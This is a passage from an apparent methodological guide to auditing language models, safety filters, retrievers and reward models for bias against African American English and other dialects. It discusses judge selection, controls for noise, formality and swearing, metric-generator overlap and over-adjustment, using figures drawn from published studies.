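Besides asking prospective judges whether they speak the dialect, the auditor should ask where they learned it, whom they use it with, and whether they write it. All of VALUE's judges came from Atlanta, so their approval is weaker evidence about AAE in Detroit or Los Angeles. Most of the raters in *DiaLLM* were men, and the paper implies that some were among its authors. People who built a generator should not judge its output, even if they speak the dialect.

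Two judges, the number Abdullah and Orji used for their Nigerian statements, leave no majority when they disagree. Three judges solve that problem, but a majority vote can hide a sizeable minority. Suppose 30% of speakers would find a text unnatural. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen judges reject it is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22$$

so the text passes 78% of the time. The objectors might all be older speakers, or all from the South, and the audit would then represent them badly. A sensible compromise is to have three judges read every text and at least ten read a random sample of a hundred or so, and to publish the share of judges who accepted each text.

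The auditor can keep disputed texts in the data and calculate the gap separately for texts that all the judges accepted and texts they disagreed on. If the model penalises only the disputed texts, the cause may be something that many speakers find odd.

### Disagreement and model judges

How much speakers disagree varies greatly between dialects. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, had four language models answer 1,000 prompts in AAE, three dialects of English from Britain, and West Frisian, a language of the Netherlands closely related to English. Three native speakers judged every answer on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it was in the right variety, made sense and was grammatical. An answer passed only if it met all six. Five models then tried to predict the speakers' majority verdict:

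| Variety | Agreement between speakers (AC1) | Average accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.98 | 83.7% |
| Yorkshire | 0.96 | 79.6% |
| Geordie (Newcastle) | 0.67 | 59.7% |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 76.6% |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 55.5% |

Among the English dialects, the models did worst where the speakers disagreed most. Part of this is unavoidable, because a majority of three uncertain people is sometimes wrong. Speakers passed about 40% of the Cornish answers, so if the AC1 of 0.51 refers to this overall verdict, any two speakers agreed about 75% of the time, as they would if each independently misjudged 15% of the answers. A perfect judge would then match their majority 94% of the time. The model judges matched it 55.5% of the time, so noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of their failure. Li and de Wynter suggest that the models have seen too little of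 these dialects and that small differences between dialects are hard to learn.

The AAE results are weak evidence that models can judge AAE, even though they look much better. Speakers passed about 92% of the AAE answers, so if the judging test had the same mix of passes and failures, a program that passed everything would be right about 92% of the time, while the best model judge scored 90.9%. The speakers' near-perfect agreement has a similar explanation, since AC1 is high when nearly all verdicts are the same.

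The criteria also covered overall quality, including whether an answer was complete and followed the prompt. None covered whether the dialect was exaggerated, so a correct and grammatical caricature could pass. An auditor therefore can't cite the 0.98 as proof that speakers agree about naturalness.

Auditors are most likely to want a model judge for dialects with few available speakers, but that is where model judges are least reliable. When Li and de Wynter trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on human verdicts, its accuracy on Cornish rose from 55.2% to 70.0%. When they added training examples that another model had written and labelled, its accuracy on Cornish fell below what it had been without any training. The few available speakers' time is therefore best spent rating the guises that the audit will use.

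### When the scorer knows the generator's words

An auditor could check the dialect without speakers or model judges by counting words and constructions from a list of known dialect features. Han's Korean study shows that this check can fail badly when the generator uses the same list.

Han wanted a substitute for real dialect as training data because the licence for the Korean recordings forbids sharing them. A program inserted dialect words from five regions into standard sentences. Han trained one copy of a language model on this artificial text and another on real dialect, tested both on KoDialectBench, a set of 1,000 items, and calculated a recovery rate from their scores:

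$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{artificial} - \text{untrained}}{\text{real} - \text{untrained}}$$

The model without dialect training scored 0.0337 for the amount of dialect vocabulary in its writing, compared with 0.1412 for the model trained on real data and 0.1329 for the best model trained on artificial data. Artificial data therefore recovered 92.3% of the gain from real data (0.0992 / 0.1075). Recovery was 119.3% on a score for using words from the correct region, which, taken at face value, would mean that artificial dialect is better than real dialect.

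Han treated that figure as a warning and compared the scorer's word lists with the generator's. All 12,790 of the scorer's words for the island of Jeju were among the generator's 13,913. The same complete overlap held for the other four regions, so the score could not show whether a model had learned the dialect or only the generator's vocabulary.

Han then withheld a fifth of the dialect words from the generator, made a new training set of the same size and trained another model. This table gives the recovery for a model trained with the full list and for the new one. The two vocabulary scores count only the withheld words:

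| Measure | Full list | A fifth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of dialect vocabulary | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Words from the correct region | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding dialect | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to dialect that people produced | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The three measures that did not use the list rose slightly, by no more than the difference Han had seen between two runs of the same recipe. The new model was about as good at dialect as the old one, but its vocabulary score had fallen sharply. This contrast shows that the vocabulary score mostly measured which words the program had. The 8.1% should therefore not be read as the true quality of the artificial data, since a model can't learn words from a program that doesn't have them.

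Han proposes a statistic for this overlap, called metric–construction coverage:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{|V_{\text{eval}} \cap V_{\text{construct}}|}{|V_{\text{eval}}|}$$

$V_{\text{eval}}$ is the set of features that the scorer counts, and $V_{\text{construct}}$ is the set that the generator can produce. If a scorer counts 20 features and the generator has rules for 15 of them, MCC is 0.75. Han kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scorer's list of features. The median recovery rose from −54.8% at an MCC of 0 to 32.8% at 0.5 and 84.8% at 1. When MCC was low, the scorer also separated real from untrained output less clearly, and the estimates became very unstable. At an MCC of 0, they ranged from −191% to about 10%.

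The study concerns training data rather than guises. Han ran no human evaluation, so it doesn't show which texts a Korean speaker would find natural. The main comparison also used one training run per condition, and the two training sets shared only two thirds of their source sentences. A separately sampled set gave nearly the same result, 8.4%, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

An auditor should not validate a dialect generator with the same feature list used to build it. If one program inserts eWAVE features and a second program finds them in the output, the auditor has confirmed only that the features were inserted. Similarly, an auditor who adjusts a generator until seven features occur as often as they do in a corpus can't then use those seven frequencies as evidence that the text is realistic.

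A better check uses features that played no part in making the text. With VALUE, an auditor could count habitual "be", which occurs in about 44 of every 10,000 sentences in the AAE tweets but should be almost absent from VALUE's output, however accurate the program's rules are.

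## Separating dialect from errors, formality and topic

Even if a pair keeps its meaning and sounds natural to speakers, the cause of a gap can still be unclear. Suppose a model rates the writer of "she working late cus they short staffed" as less competent than the writer of "She is working late because they are short-staffed." The model may be reacting to the AAE grammar. But it may also mark down anything that looks like a mistake, any dialect, or any casual message. An auditor can test these explanations by adding versions that have the suspected cause but no AAE:

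| Possible cause of the gap | Version to add |
|---|---|
| Any departure from standard text | Standard text with random errors |
| Any ungrammatical construction | Standard text with an error that AAE speakers do not make |
| Any dialect | The same text in a different dialect |
| Swearing or informality | Casual SAE with the same swear words |
| Subject matter | SAE texts on other subjects |

### Random errors

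Hofmann and colleagues made a noisy copy of the SAE side of the translated tweets. A program changed each word with a probability of 25%, either by altering its letters or by inserting, deleting or replacing a whole word. One tweet came out as "why does my life have to bWe harder?" They then measured how strongly the AAE tweets and the noisy texts evoked the 1933 stereotypes of African Americans, and how well the models could predict each kind of text:

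| Model | Stereotype score, AAE | Stereotype score, noisy SAE | Perplexity, AAE | Perplexity, noisy SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.099 | 0.065 | 339 | 882 |
| RoBERTa | 0.142 | 0.089 | 59 | 303 |
| T5 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 46 | 127 |
| Average | 0.097 | 0.048 | | |

(RoBERTa and T5 need a different version of perplexity, so those figures are comparable only within a row.)

The noisy text evoked the stereotypes about half as strongly as the dialect text, even though it was much harder to predict. If unfamiliarity alone explained the stereotypes, the noisy text should have evoked them more strongly.

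Half is still a large share, and in GPT-2 random errors produced about two thirds of the AAE score. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, random changes sometimes imitate AAE, for example by deleting "is", but this can't have happened often. If insertions, deletions and replacements were equally likely, any given "is" had only about a 4% chance of being deleted. Part of the effect is therefore probably a response to messy text in general.

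The control also doesn't account for formality or swearing. The program added noise to the crowdworkers' SAE versions, so the noisy texts are still formal and still lack the swear words that the workers removed. The difference between 0.097 and 0.048 therefore includes the effects of formality and swearing as well as dialect. Adding the noise to casual SAE tweets would have made a better control.

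Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used heavier noise in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They had GPT-4o translate 350 Wikipedia articles from seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then gave ten models, including GPT-5 mini, both versions of a text, labelled as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B", and had them assign adjectives to the two writers. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the dialect writer gets only adjectives for the stereotyped trait, such as "uneducated", and the standard German writer gets only adjectives for its opposite.

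The control replaced the dialect version with standard text in which a program had altered each word with a probability of 50%. The models reacted more strongly to dialect than to this noisy text on five traits: careless, closed-minded, rural, bad-tempered and uneducated. For "careless" and "rural", the difference was significant in every model. The result for "careless" is striking because errors in about half the words of a text are good evidence of a careless writer.

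"Friendly", the only favourable trait on the list, was the exception. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but in this task the models more often linked them to unfriendliness, and dialect did not consistently have a stronger effect than noise. The models' answers about friendliness may therefore have little to do with dialect itself.

A fixed error rate does not guarantee a fair comparison. Nearly every word of a North Frisian article differs from standard German, so a text with 50% noise may still be closer to the standard than the dialect version is. Lin and colleagues dealt with this by matching perplexity, adding errors to ReDial's standard English problems step by step until the perplexity passed that of the AAE versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, this raised the average from 9.4 to more than 17.5. At similar perplexity, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 Medium still solved fewer problems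 in AAE than in misspelled standard English. Phi-3 Mini, the smallest of the three, did not solve fewer in AAE, so general difficulty could explain its whole loss on the dialect.

The result for the larger models is fairly convincing, because a random error can corrupt a number needed to solve the problem, while the AAE writers had to keep every number. But the AAE versions also contain conversational fillers and at least one probable change of meaning, which random errors do not reproduce.

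Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested safety filters that check requests to image generators for harmful content. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 standard prompts in five dialects. For each dialect separately, the researchers added typing errors to the standard prompts until the errors changed them about as much as the dialect had. They measured the change with CLIP, a model that represents a text as a list of numbers.

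How much of the dialect effect typing errors could explain depended on the filter. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless standard prompts, 32.4% of the AAE versions and 43.8% of the Chicano English versions, while matched typing errors changed its rate by only about 0.1 points. For LatentGuard, AAE raised false alarms by 4.3 points and typing errors raised them by 3.1, so errors could account for most of the increase. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more harmful prompts, with its detection rate falling by 4.6 points in Jamaican English and by 2.8 points with matched errors. An auditor therefore has to run the noise control on the system under audit rather than rely on results from another system.

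Kim and colleagues also argue that the filters do not penalise unfamiliar grammar in general, because Indian English produced almost no gap. The harmful prompts are weak evidence for this, since their Indian English versions were so close to the originals (a similarity of 0.97) that a filter had little to react to. The harmless prompts are better evidence. Their Indian English and Singaporean English versions were about equally similar to the originals (0.75 and 0.74), but only Singaporean English increased NSFW-T's false alarms.

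### Other dialects and single features

A model might also react to AAE only because it is a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with the opening sentences of 226 stories from a reading-comprehension test, written in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. The average stereotype scores were 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and Americans hold some similar stereotypes about its speakers, so its intermediate score makes sense.

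The rule-based program by Ziems and colleagues generated these dialect versions. It has many more features for AAE than for Appalachian English. If the AAE stories contained more changes, part of their higher score may come from feature density. That would not explain the low score for Indian English, which the program also changes heavily. Speakers judged about a third of the program's altered Indian English questions faulty, so the low score is also mild evidence that broken sentences alone do not evoke these stereotypes.

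The average combines models with different results. RoBERTa scored 0.053 for AAE and 0.046 for Indian English, so it barely distinguished the two. T5's score for AAE was not significantly above zero.

The scores also measure only stereotypes about African Americans. A model could associate Indian English with other negative adjectives and still score zero. To test for bias against dialects in general, auditors need adjectives that fit each group. Abdullah and Orji found that AAE and Nigerian Pidgin evoked different negative words. This is evidence against a single reaction to all non-standard English, though a language model wrote the Pidgin.

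Comparing single features avoids some of these problems. "Fixin to" means the same as "finna" but is typical of Southern dialects in general. Hofmann and colleagues found that it scored 0.033, compared with 0.070 for "finna". However, RoBERTa accounted for about two thirds of the "finna" average with a fifth of the measurements. It scored 0.230, compared with 0.037 for GPT-2 and 0.023 for T5. The "finna" phrases, such as "she finna help", also lack "is", which has an effect of its own. An auditor who repeats the test should include "is" in both versions or neither.

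The invented error is a better control. Hofmann and colleagues replaced "he is going" with "he am going", which is not a feature of AAE. This changes the same verb that AAE speakers can leave out, as in "she parking", and keeps the rest of the phrase the same. The invented error scored −0.005, compared with 0.058 for phrases that leave out "is" or "are", so only the AAE feature evoked the stereotypes.

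This is good evidence that not every departure from standard grammar has the same effect. Still, "he am going" is so rare that a model may have learned no associations with it. A harder test would use errors that many people make, such as "could of" for "could have", because models may have learned to associate those with a lack of education.

These experiments used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, all from 2019. Newer models handle errors better and have had much more training on how to talk about people, so their responses to noise and other dialects could be stronger or weaker. The controls are easy to repeat. If a company does not reveal its model's word probabilities, the auditor can ask the model for a rating or a yes-or-no decision instead.

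### How much swearing could explain

In over 10% of the translated pairs, as Harvey and colleagues found, the AAE side has more swearing. It is possible to calculate whether this could have caused the whole gap. On the translated pairs alone, the models that Hofmann and colleagues tested chose "convicted" for 67.6% of the AAE statements and 59.1% of the SAE ones, a gap of 8.5 points. Suppose that 10% of the pairs differ in swearing and the other 90% show no gap at all. By the same reasoning as the bound on meaning drift, the gap in the affected pairs would have to be

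$$\frac{8.5}{0.10} = 85 \text{ points}$$

This would require the models to convict almost everyone who swore and acquit almost everyone who did not, which is impossible if the affected pairs are otherwise typical. The models convicted 59.1% of the SAE writers, and the AAE rate can't go above 100%, so the largest possible gap is 40.9 points. Swearing in 10% of pairs could then explain at most 4.1 of the 8.5 points. Even if a longer list of swear words raised the share to 20%, swearing would have to produce a gap of 42.5 points in those pairs to explain the full 8.5, slightly more than the maximum.

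Swearing could still account for much of the gap, so auditors should measure its effect directly. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) describes running the same experiments with and without texts that contain swear words from a list of 363. With paired texts, auditors need only leave out pairs whose two versions contain different numbers of swear words.

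The effect probably also depends on what the model has to judge. Kondapally and colleagues, for example, had models rate both rudeness and intelligence. A swear word is reasonable evidence of rudeness but very weak evidence about intelligence, so the missing swear words are more likely to affect the rudeness ratings.

### Why formality is harder to dismiss

The crowdworkers were told to use formal English with correct punctuation, so formality differs in nearly every pair. The calculation for swearing therefore does not rule out formality as an explanation. If all the pairs differ in formality, an average effect of 8.5 points is enough to explain the whole gap in convictions, without an unusually large effect in any pair.

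Effects of roughly this size occur without any dialect. In the loan audit described in the section on translation, Gemma 3 27B approved formal applications 4.4 points more often than casual ones. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, programming and essays, two models took off more marks for informal language than for the other styles tested, despite instructions not to. The paper suggests that models learn to associate casual writing with poor content because so much of their training text is formal. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

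Pairs that start from standard text have the same weakness. In one image prompt from Kim and colleagues, a boy on a skateboard performs a "dynamic jump trick", and in the AAE version he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". The NSFW-T filter scored the standard version 0.05 for harmful content and the AAE version 0.92. A version with matched typing errors scored 0.04. Typing errors therefore don't explain the increase, and neither does AAE grammar, because the printed part of the prompt contains none. The filter may have reacted to "sick", which is slang in many varieties of English.

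ReDial also mixes dialect with informality. Lin and colleagues found that the five word fragments that best distinguish its AAE prompts from the standard ones were the apostrophe, "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". "Up" comes from phrases like "wrap it up", where the standard prompt has "encode the answer". GPT-4o tended to lose more accuracy on prompts with more of these fragments (a correlation of −0.32). Lin and colleagues attribute the fragments to AAE's conversational norms. Some of them are AAE, but "gotta" and "wrap it up" are also ordinary casual English, so the correlation can't show whether dialect or informality causes the errors.

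### Four versions of each text

To separate dialect from formality, an auditor needs four versions of each text instead of two. Here is a tenant's message to a landlord:

| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | "The heater is usually off at night. Please send someone to repair it." | "The heater be off at night. Please send someone to repair it." |
| Casual | "heater's usually off at night, can u send somebody" | "heater be off at night, can u send somebody" |

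Within each row, only the grammar of AAE changes. Within each column, only the formality changes. Suppose a model marks 70% of the formal SAE messages as urgent, 64% of the casual SAE messages, 65% of the formal AAE messages and 55% of the casual AAE messages. An audit that compared casual AAE with formal SAE, as the translated tweets do, would report a gap of 15 points. The casual SAE version makes it possible to split this gap:

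$$70 - 55 = \underbrace{(70 - 64)}_{\text{formality}} + \underbrace{(64 - 55)}_{\text{dialect}} = 6 + 9$$

Dialect lowers results by 9 points in casual messages but by only 5 in formal ones (70 − 65). This difference is an interaction, and the auditor should report both figures rather than their average of 7, which understates the loss for tenants who write casually in AAE. If results vary equally in all four versions, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many texts as detecting an average effect of the same size.

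Formal AAE is the hardest version to write. Speakers tend to avoid stigmatised features in formal writing, so "The heater be off" followed by a polite request may sound odd. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* surveyed 104 Black Americans, who tended to prefer mainstream English from chatbots in formal settings. They were judging what a machine should write, but their preference suggests that a formal AAE guise needs its own naturalness check. If speakers reject it, the auditor can drop both formal versions and compare casual AAE with casual SAE. That comparison is still fair, but it can't show whether the effect of dialect changes with formality. The German Wikipedia articles are a rare example of formal dialect writing that researchers didn't request.

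*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* covers self-introductions and short messages, but these differ in content as well as formality. If the dialect gap is larger for messages, either difference may be the reason, so using two kinds of text is not enough to separate them.

Auditors can cross dialect with errors in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues did with the four formats in their audit of Rufus. They describe the formats as levels of formality, but word choice stayed the same across them. Typing errors worsened responses more in the minoritized dialects than in SAE. Singaporean English prompts with typing errors led to significantly more incorrect answers than SAE prompts with typing errors. With 30 questions per combination, however, the audit could easily have missed moderate differences for the other dialects.

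### Topic

Both versions of a pair have the same subject, but the size of the gap may depend on which subjects the audit includes. A model might treat the two dialects alike when people write about football but differently when they write about the police. The simplest check is to calculate the gap separately for each subject. Bui and colleagues did this with the German articles and found similar scores for all subjects, including about 0.50 for both biography and geography. This suggests that the choice of subject matters little for encyclopedia articles, but these cover a narrower range of subjects than people's messages to chatbots.

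Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, so that topic could vary as it does in real life. Besides the conviction question, they asked whether a murderer should get the death penalty rather than life in prison and whether a person's IQ is low.

| Decision | AAE tweets | Their SAE translations | Unrelated AAE tweets | Unrelated SAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 67.6% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
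| Sentenced to death | 27.3% | 24.3% | 28.4% | 19.9% |
| Low IQ | 65.2% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 59.9% |

When the tweets are unrelated instead of matched in meaning, the gap in convictions falls from 8.5 to 2.7 points, but the gap in death sentences rises from 3.0 to 8.5 points and the gap in low-IQ judgements rises from 4.7 to 10.8. An auditor could therefore conclude that matching the meaning reveals more bias or less, depending on which outcome they measured.

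The table also allows a rough test of formality, because nobody edited the unrelated SAE tweets. If formality makes models' decisions more lenient, the formal translations should receive more lenient decisions than these tweets. Their conviction rate was 9.1 points lower, so formality may explain much of the gap in convictions. But the translations received more death sentences than the unrelated SAE tweets and about the same share of low-IQ judgements, so formality is a less convincing explanation for those gaps. The test is rough because the translations also differ from the unrelated SAE tweets in subject. They share their subjects with the AAE tweets, and those subjects might have made the decisions harsher.

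An auditor could separate the effects of formality and topic by asking SAE speakers to rewrite the formal translations casually. Comparing the casual and formal versions would show the effect of formality, since the topic stays the same. Comparing the casual versions with unrelated SAE tweets would roughly show the effect of topic.

### When an adjustment removes the effect

Controls can also remove part of the dialect effect an auditor wants to measure. AAE texts usually have higher perplexity than SAE texts, so an auditor may want to hold perplexity fixed by keeping only pairs with similar perplexity or by adding it to a regression. But perplexity reflects how rarely models have seen AAE, as well as errors and bad writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* shows that models can favour SAE even where AAE is the natural choice. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes",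 five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

Dialect therefore partly causes high perplexity, which may be one of the ways dialect leads to worse treatment. Suppose using AAE lowers applicants' scores by 8 points, 5 because the model handles unfamiliar text poorly and 3 because it associates AAE with negative traits. An audit that holds perplexity fixed will report a loss of about 3 points. This is a sensible estimate of the effect of the negative associations, but the applicants still lose 8 points. Statisticians call the mistake of reporting 3 as the whole effect *over-adjustment*.

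If an auditor keeps only pairs with similar perplexity, the remaining pairs will mostly be those with few dialect features, such as the tweet in which only "ppl" and some contractions changed. The auditor would then be measuring the effect of a dialect using texts that barely contain it.

Kim and colleagues showed how much unfamiliarity can matter by retraining a safety filter on different mixtures of standard and dialect prompts, keeping the total number the same. When all the training prompts were in SAE, the false-alarm rate for the dialects differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of them were in dialect, the difference was about 0.1 points. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, so the filter may have learned GPT-5.4's habits rather than those of speakers. Even so, lack of exposure caused nearly all of the gap in this experiment.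 An auditor who had adjusted for unfamiliarity would have found almost no bias in the SAE-only filter, even though it wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts in dialect than in SAE.

The same caution applies to subtracting the result of a noise control. OpenAI's moderation tool detected 4.6 points fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English, and subtracting the effect of matched errors leaves 1.8 points. The 1.8-point figure estimates the effect of Jamaican English beyond what equally large random changes would cause, but people who write in Jamaican English still lose the full 4.6 points of protection, so the audit should report both figures.

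To decide what to adjust for, an auditor can imagine a person who speaks both varieties writing the same message to the same reader, once in each variety. The two versions would probably be about equally formal and contain similar swearing and typing errors, so the auditor should remove any of these differences. The AAE version would still be less familiar to the model, so the auditor should keep that difference.

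Conversational phrases such as "feel me?" are harder to classify because they belong to both the dialect and the casual style, so it is best to report results with and without them. Auditors should not remove a phrase only because the model misinterprets it. Rufus often treated questions without "is" as product searches, and an auditor who had discarded those questions as unclear would have missed the audit's most useful finding.

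## How much results change with the way the pairs were made

Most audits use pairs made in only one way, so a reader can't tell how much the result depends on that choice. A few research teams have tested the same question with two kinds of text. The gap was usually in the same direction both times, but its size varied a lot, and for one type of model the direction changed.

### Human and rule-made AAE in ReDial

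Lin and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, because both of their AAE sets start from the same standard English problems. For one set, AAE speakers rewrote the problems. For the other, the team used Multi-VALUE's rules to add AAE grammar at five densities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models in this test generally solved fewer problems as the density rose. But for every model except Phi-3 Mini, even the densest rule-made text lowered accuracy less than the human rewrites did, usually by a wide margin.

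The human rewrites caused these losses, in percentage points:

| Model | Loss on all 1,216 problems | Largest loss on one of the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.6 | 47.1 (AsyncHow, planning) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.2 | 30.0 (GSM8K, maths) |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 20.0 (GSM8K, maths) |
| Phi-3 Medium | 5.9 | 22.0 (MBPP, programming) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4.6 | 20.0 (MBPP, programming) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that rules miss much of how people use AAE in context. Their evidence is that GPT-4o's losses correlate more strongly with the five word fragments most typical of the human rewrites (−0.318) than with a list of 12 words, such as "finna" and "ain't", based on documented AAE features (−0.256).

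These correlations are weak support. The team counted both lists in the human rewrites, so neither correlation describes rule-made text. Three of the five fragments are also on the list of 12. The counts may also reflect the type of problem. In the printed planning problem, the AAE version repeats "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2" for six pairs of steps, so it is full of apostrophes and "gotta". If other planning problems are similar, any list with those two items will correlate with GPT-4o's losses, because GPT-4o lost most on planning.

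A rival explanation is that the writers made some problems less clear. In standard English, the printed programming problem ends with an instruction to name the function python_function. The AAE version has "make sure the function name right, which gotta python_function". AAE speakers can leave out "is", but not the "be" that belongs after "gotta", so the missing "be" is probably a mistake. A model that misses the instruction may write a function that is correct except for its name and still fail the test. A rule-based program would have left most of the instruction unchanged.

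GPT-4o's losses in AAE suggest that the wording of instructions matters a great deal. Planning problems make up a fifth of ReDial but account for 9.3 of the 11.6 points it lost. On the other 976 problems, its score fell by only 2.9 points. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its planning score rose from 31.2% to 66.2% in AAE but hardly changed in standard English (78.3% without the instruction and 76.2% with it). GPT-4o was probably already working through the steps in standard English, while the casual wording of the AAE prompts may have led it to answer at once.

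Llama 3.1 70B had the opposite result on GSM8K, solving 68.0% of the maths problems in standard English and 92.0% in AAE. The rewriting is very unlikely to have made the arithmetic easier. With the step-by-step instruction, the standard English score rose to 86.7% while the AAE score stayed at about 93%, so the AAE wording had probably led Llama to show its working without being told.

The rewrites did not make the planning problems unsolvable, since OpenAI's o1 solved 92.5% of them in AAE and 94.2% in standard English. At most, they made the problems harder for weaker models. But the comparison can't establish whether the extra difficulty comes from AAE or from other things the writers changed. Suppose that

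$$G_{\text{rule}} = cD + a, \qquad G_{\text{human}} = D + h$$

where *D* is the effect of the dialect as speakers write it, *c* is the share of it that the rules reproduce, *a* is the effect of the program's mistakes, and *h* is the effect of everything else the writers changed. An auditor measures gaps of 5 points with rules and 9 with human writers. If *D* is 8, *c* is one half, and *a* and *h* are both 1, the rules miss half of the dialect effect. If *D* is 5, *c* is 1, *a* is 0 and *h* is 4, they miss nothing. Both sets of values give exactly the same two gaps.

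A simple experiment would narrow this down. Most ReDial prompts are a fixed instruction followed by a problem, so an auditor could keep the instruction in standard English and use the AAE version of only the problem. This would also be closer to real use, since people seldom tell a chatbot how to format its answer.

### Paired and unpaired tweets

Hofmann and colleagues used both paired and unrelated tweets. AAE writers did worse with both, but the gap in convictions was larger with paired tweets and the gap in death sentences was larger with unrelated ones. The paired results alone suggest that dialect matters nearly three times as much for convictions as for death sentences, while the results with unrelated tweets suggest that it matters more for death sentences.

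The other outcomes don't follow one pattern either. The adjectives that models linked to AAE matched the stereotypes recorded in 1933 more closely with paired text (0.383) than with unpaired text (0.284), on a measure where chance gives about 0.16. Models also linked AAE to less prestigious jobs with both kinds of text. The published test statistics imply that the strength of a job's association with AAE explained about 25% of the variation in prestige with paired text and 10% with unpaired text. The gap in judgements of low IQ was larger with unpaired text. No general correction factor would therefore turn a paired result into an unpaired one.

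### Health questions that people wrote and a program altered

A *retriever* is the part of a search engine or chatbot that selects documents for a query. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested whether six retrievers find the right answer to a health question less reliably when the question is in AAE. They used 112,165 answers from a website where doctors reply to patients.

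For the synthetic set, they took 4,999 questions in standard English and had two programs add AAE grammar and spelling, three times for each question. For the natural set, a statistical model picked out 647 questions that patients had written in AAE, and the team compared them with 659 unrelated questions in standard English. If the doctor's original reply to question *i* came up at position $r_i$, the score for *n* questions is

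$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A reply that slips from first to second place costs its question 0.5, while one that slips from tenth to twentieth costs 0.05. The table gives the standard English score minus the AAE score:

| Retriever | Synthetic gap | Natural gap |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.091 |
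| Octen-Embedding | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

All twelve gaps are in the same direction, although the natural gap for BGE-large was not statistically significant. On average, the natural gap was 1.7 times as large as the synthetic one, but the ratio ranged from 0.7 for BGE-large to 3.3 for Qwen3. A company that chose a retriever by the synthetic results might pick Qwen3, which had the smallest synthetic gap but the second-largest gap on real questions.

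Tang and colleagues acknowledge that neither set is decisive and rely on the agreement between them. That agreement would be more convincing if the two methods' weaknesses pushed the result in opposite directions, but both could push it the same way. The programs turned "how can the renal function be monitored in a patient" into "how might can that renal functions be monitored in one patient", which few people would type, and such errors could lower a retriever's score in any dialect. The natural AAE questions were shorter (352 characters on average, against 435), which gives a retriever less to match, and were more often about periods and babies.

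The team also tested whether translating the AAE questions into standard English would fix the problem. It helped only the weaker retrievers and did not close the gap. The team treats this as a failed remedy, but it is also a sign that part of the natural gap comes from what the patients asked. However, translation errors might have hidden some of the benefit.

Tang and colleagues also tried to show that the retrievers react to more than vocabulary. They scored each query by how typical its words were of AAE or standard English, then removed the part of the gap that this score could explain. The synthetic gaps barely changed. However, BM25 only matches words, so its gap has to come from vocabulary, and it also stayed at 0.024. The adjustment evidently misses much of the effect of vocabulary, so it can't show that the other retrievers react to anything else.

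The synthetic set is still good evidence that these alterations make answers harder to find, because the question and the right answer stay the same. The natural set measures what two groups of patients would get from the system. Readers need both figures, but the natural set's result doesn't confirm that dialect caused the synthetic set's result.

### Reward models

Results from two kinds of text differ most for *reward models*, which score possible answers to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so a reward model that gives African American English low scores could teach a chatbot to avoid it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models.

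Their main set has 1,843 prompts with answers, mostly in standard English. VALUE, the program with rules for AAE grammar, converted them, and another program, PhonATe, then respelled words to reflect AAE pronunciation. In an earlier test of PhonATe, linguistics students who spoke AAE had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted answer in the study has "uploat" for "upload". The team also scored 2,365 human-written pairs, made up of the 2,019 translated tweets and the 346 pairs from Deas and colleagues.

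They reported the difference between the scores for the two versions as an effect size, in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the standard version scored higher:

| | Rule-made AAE | Pairs that people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Range across the 17 models | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Models that significantly favoured standard English | 17 | 6 |
| Models that significantly favoured AAE | 0 | 9 |

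The ranking of the models changed too. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the weakest preference for standard English on rule-made text and the strongest on the human pairs.

Mire and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the human pairs, which are mostly tweets. Reward models are built to score a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and tweets have no prompt, so the team had to leave it empty. That concern is reasonable, but the rule-made set has a problem too. Programs altered the AAE side of that set, whereas people altered the standard side of the human pairs. If reward models give lower scores to awkwardly edited text, editing would widen the gap between standard and AAE scores in the rule-made set and narrow it in the human pairs. This could explain part of the reversal even if the models treat AAE the same way in both sets.

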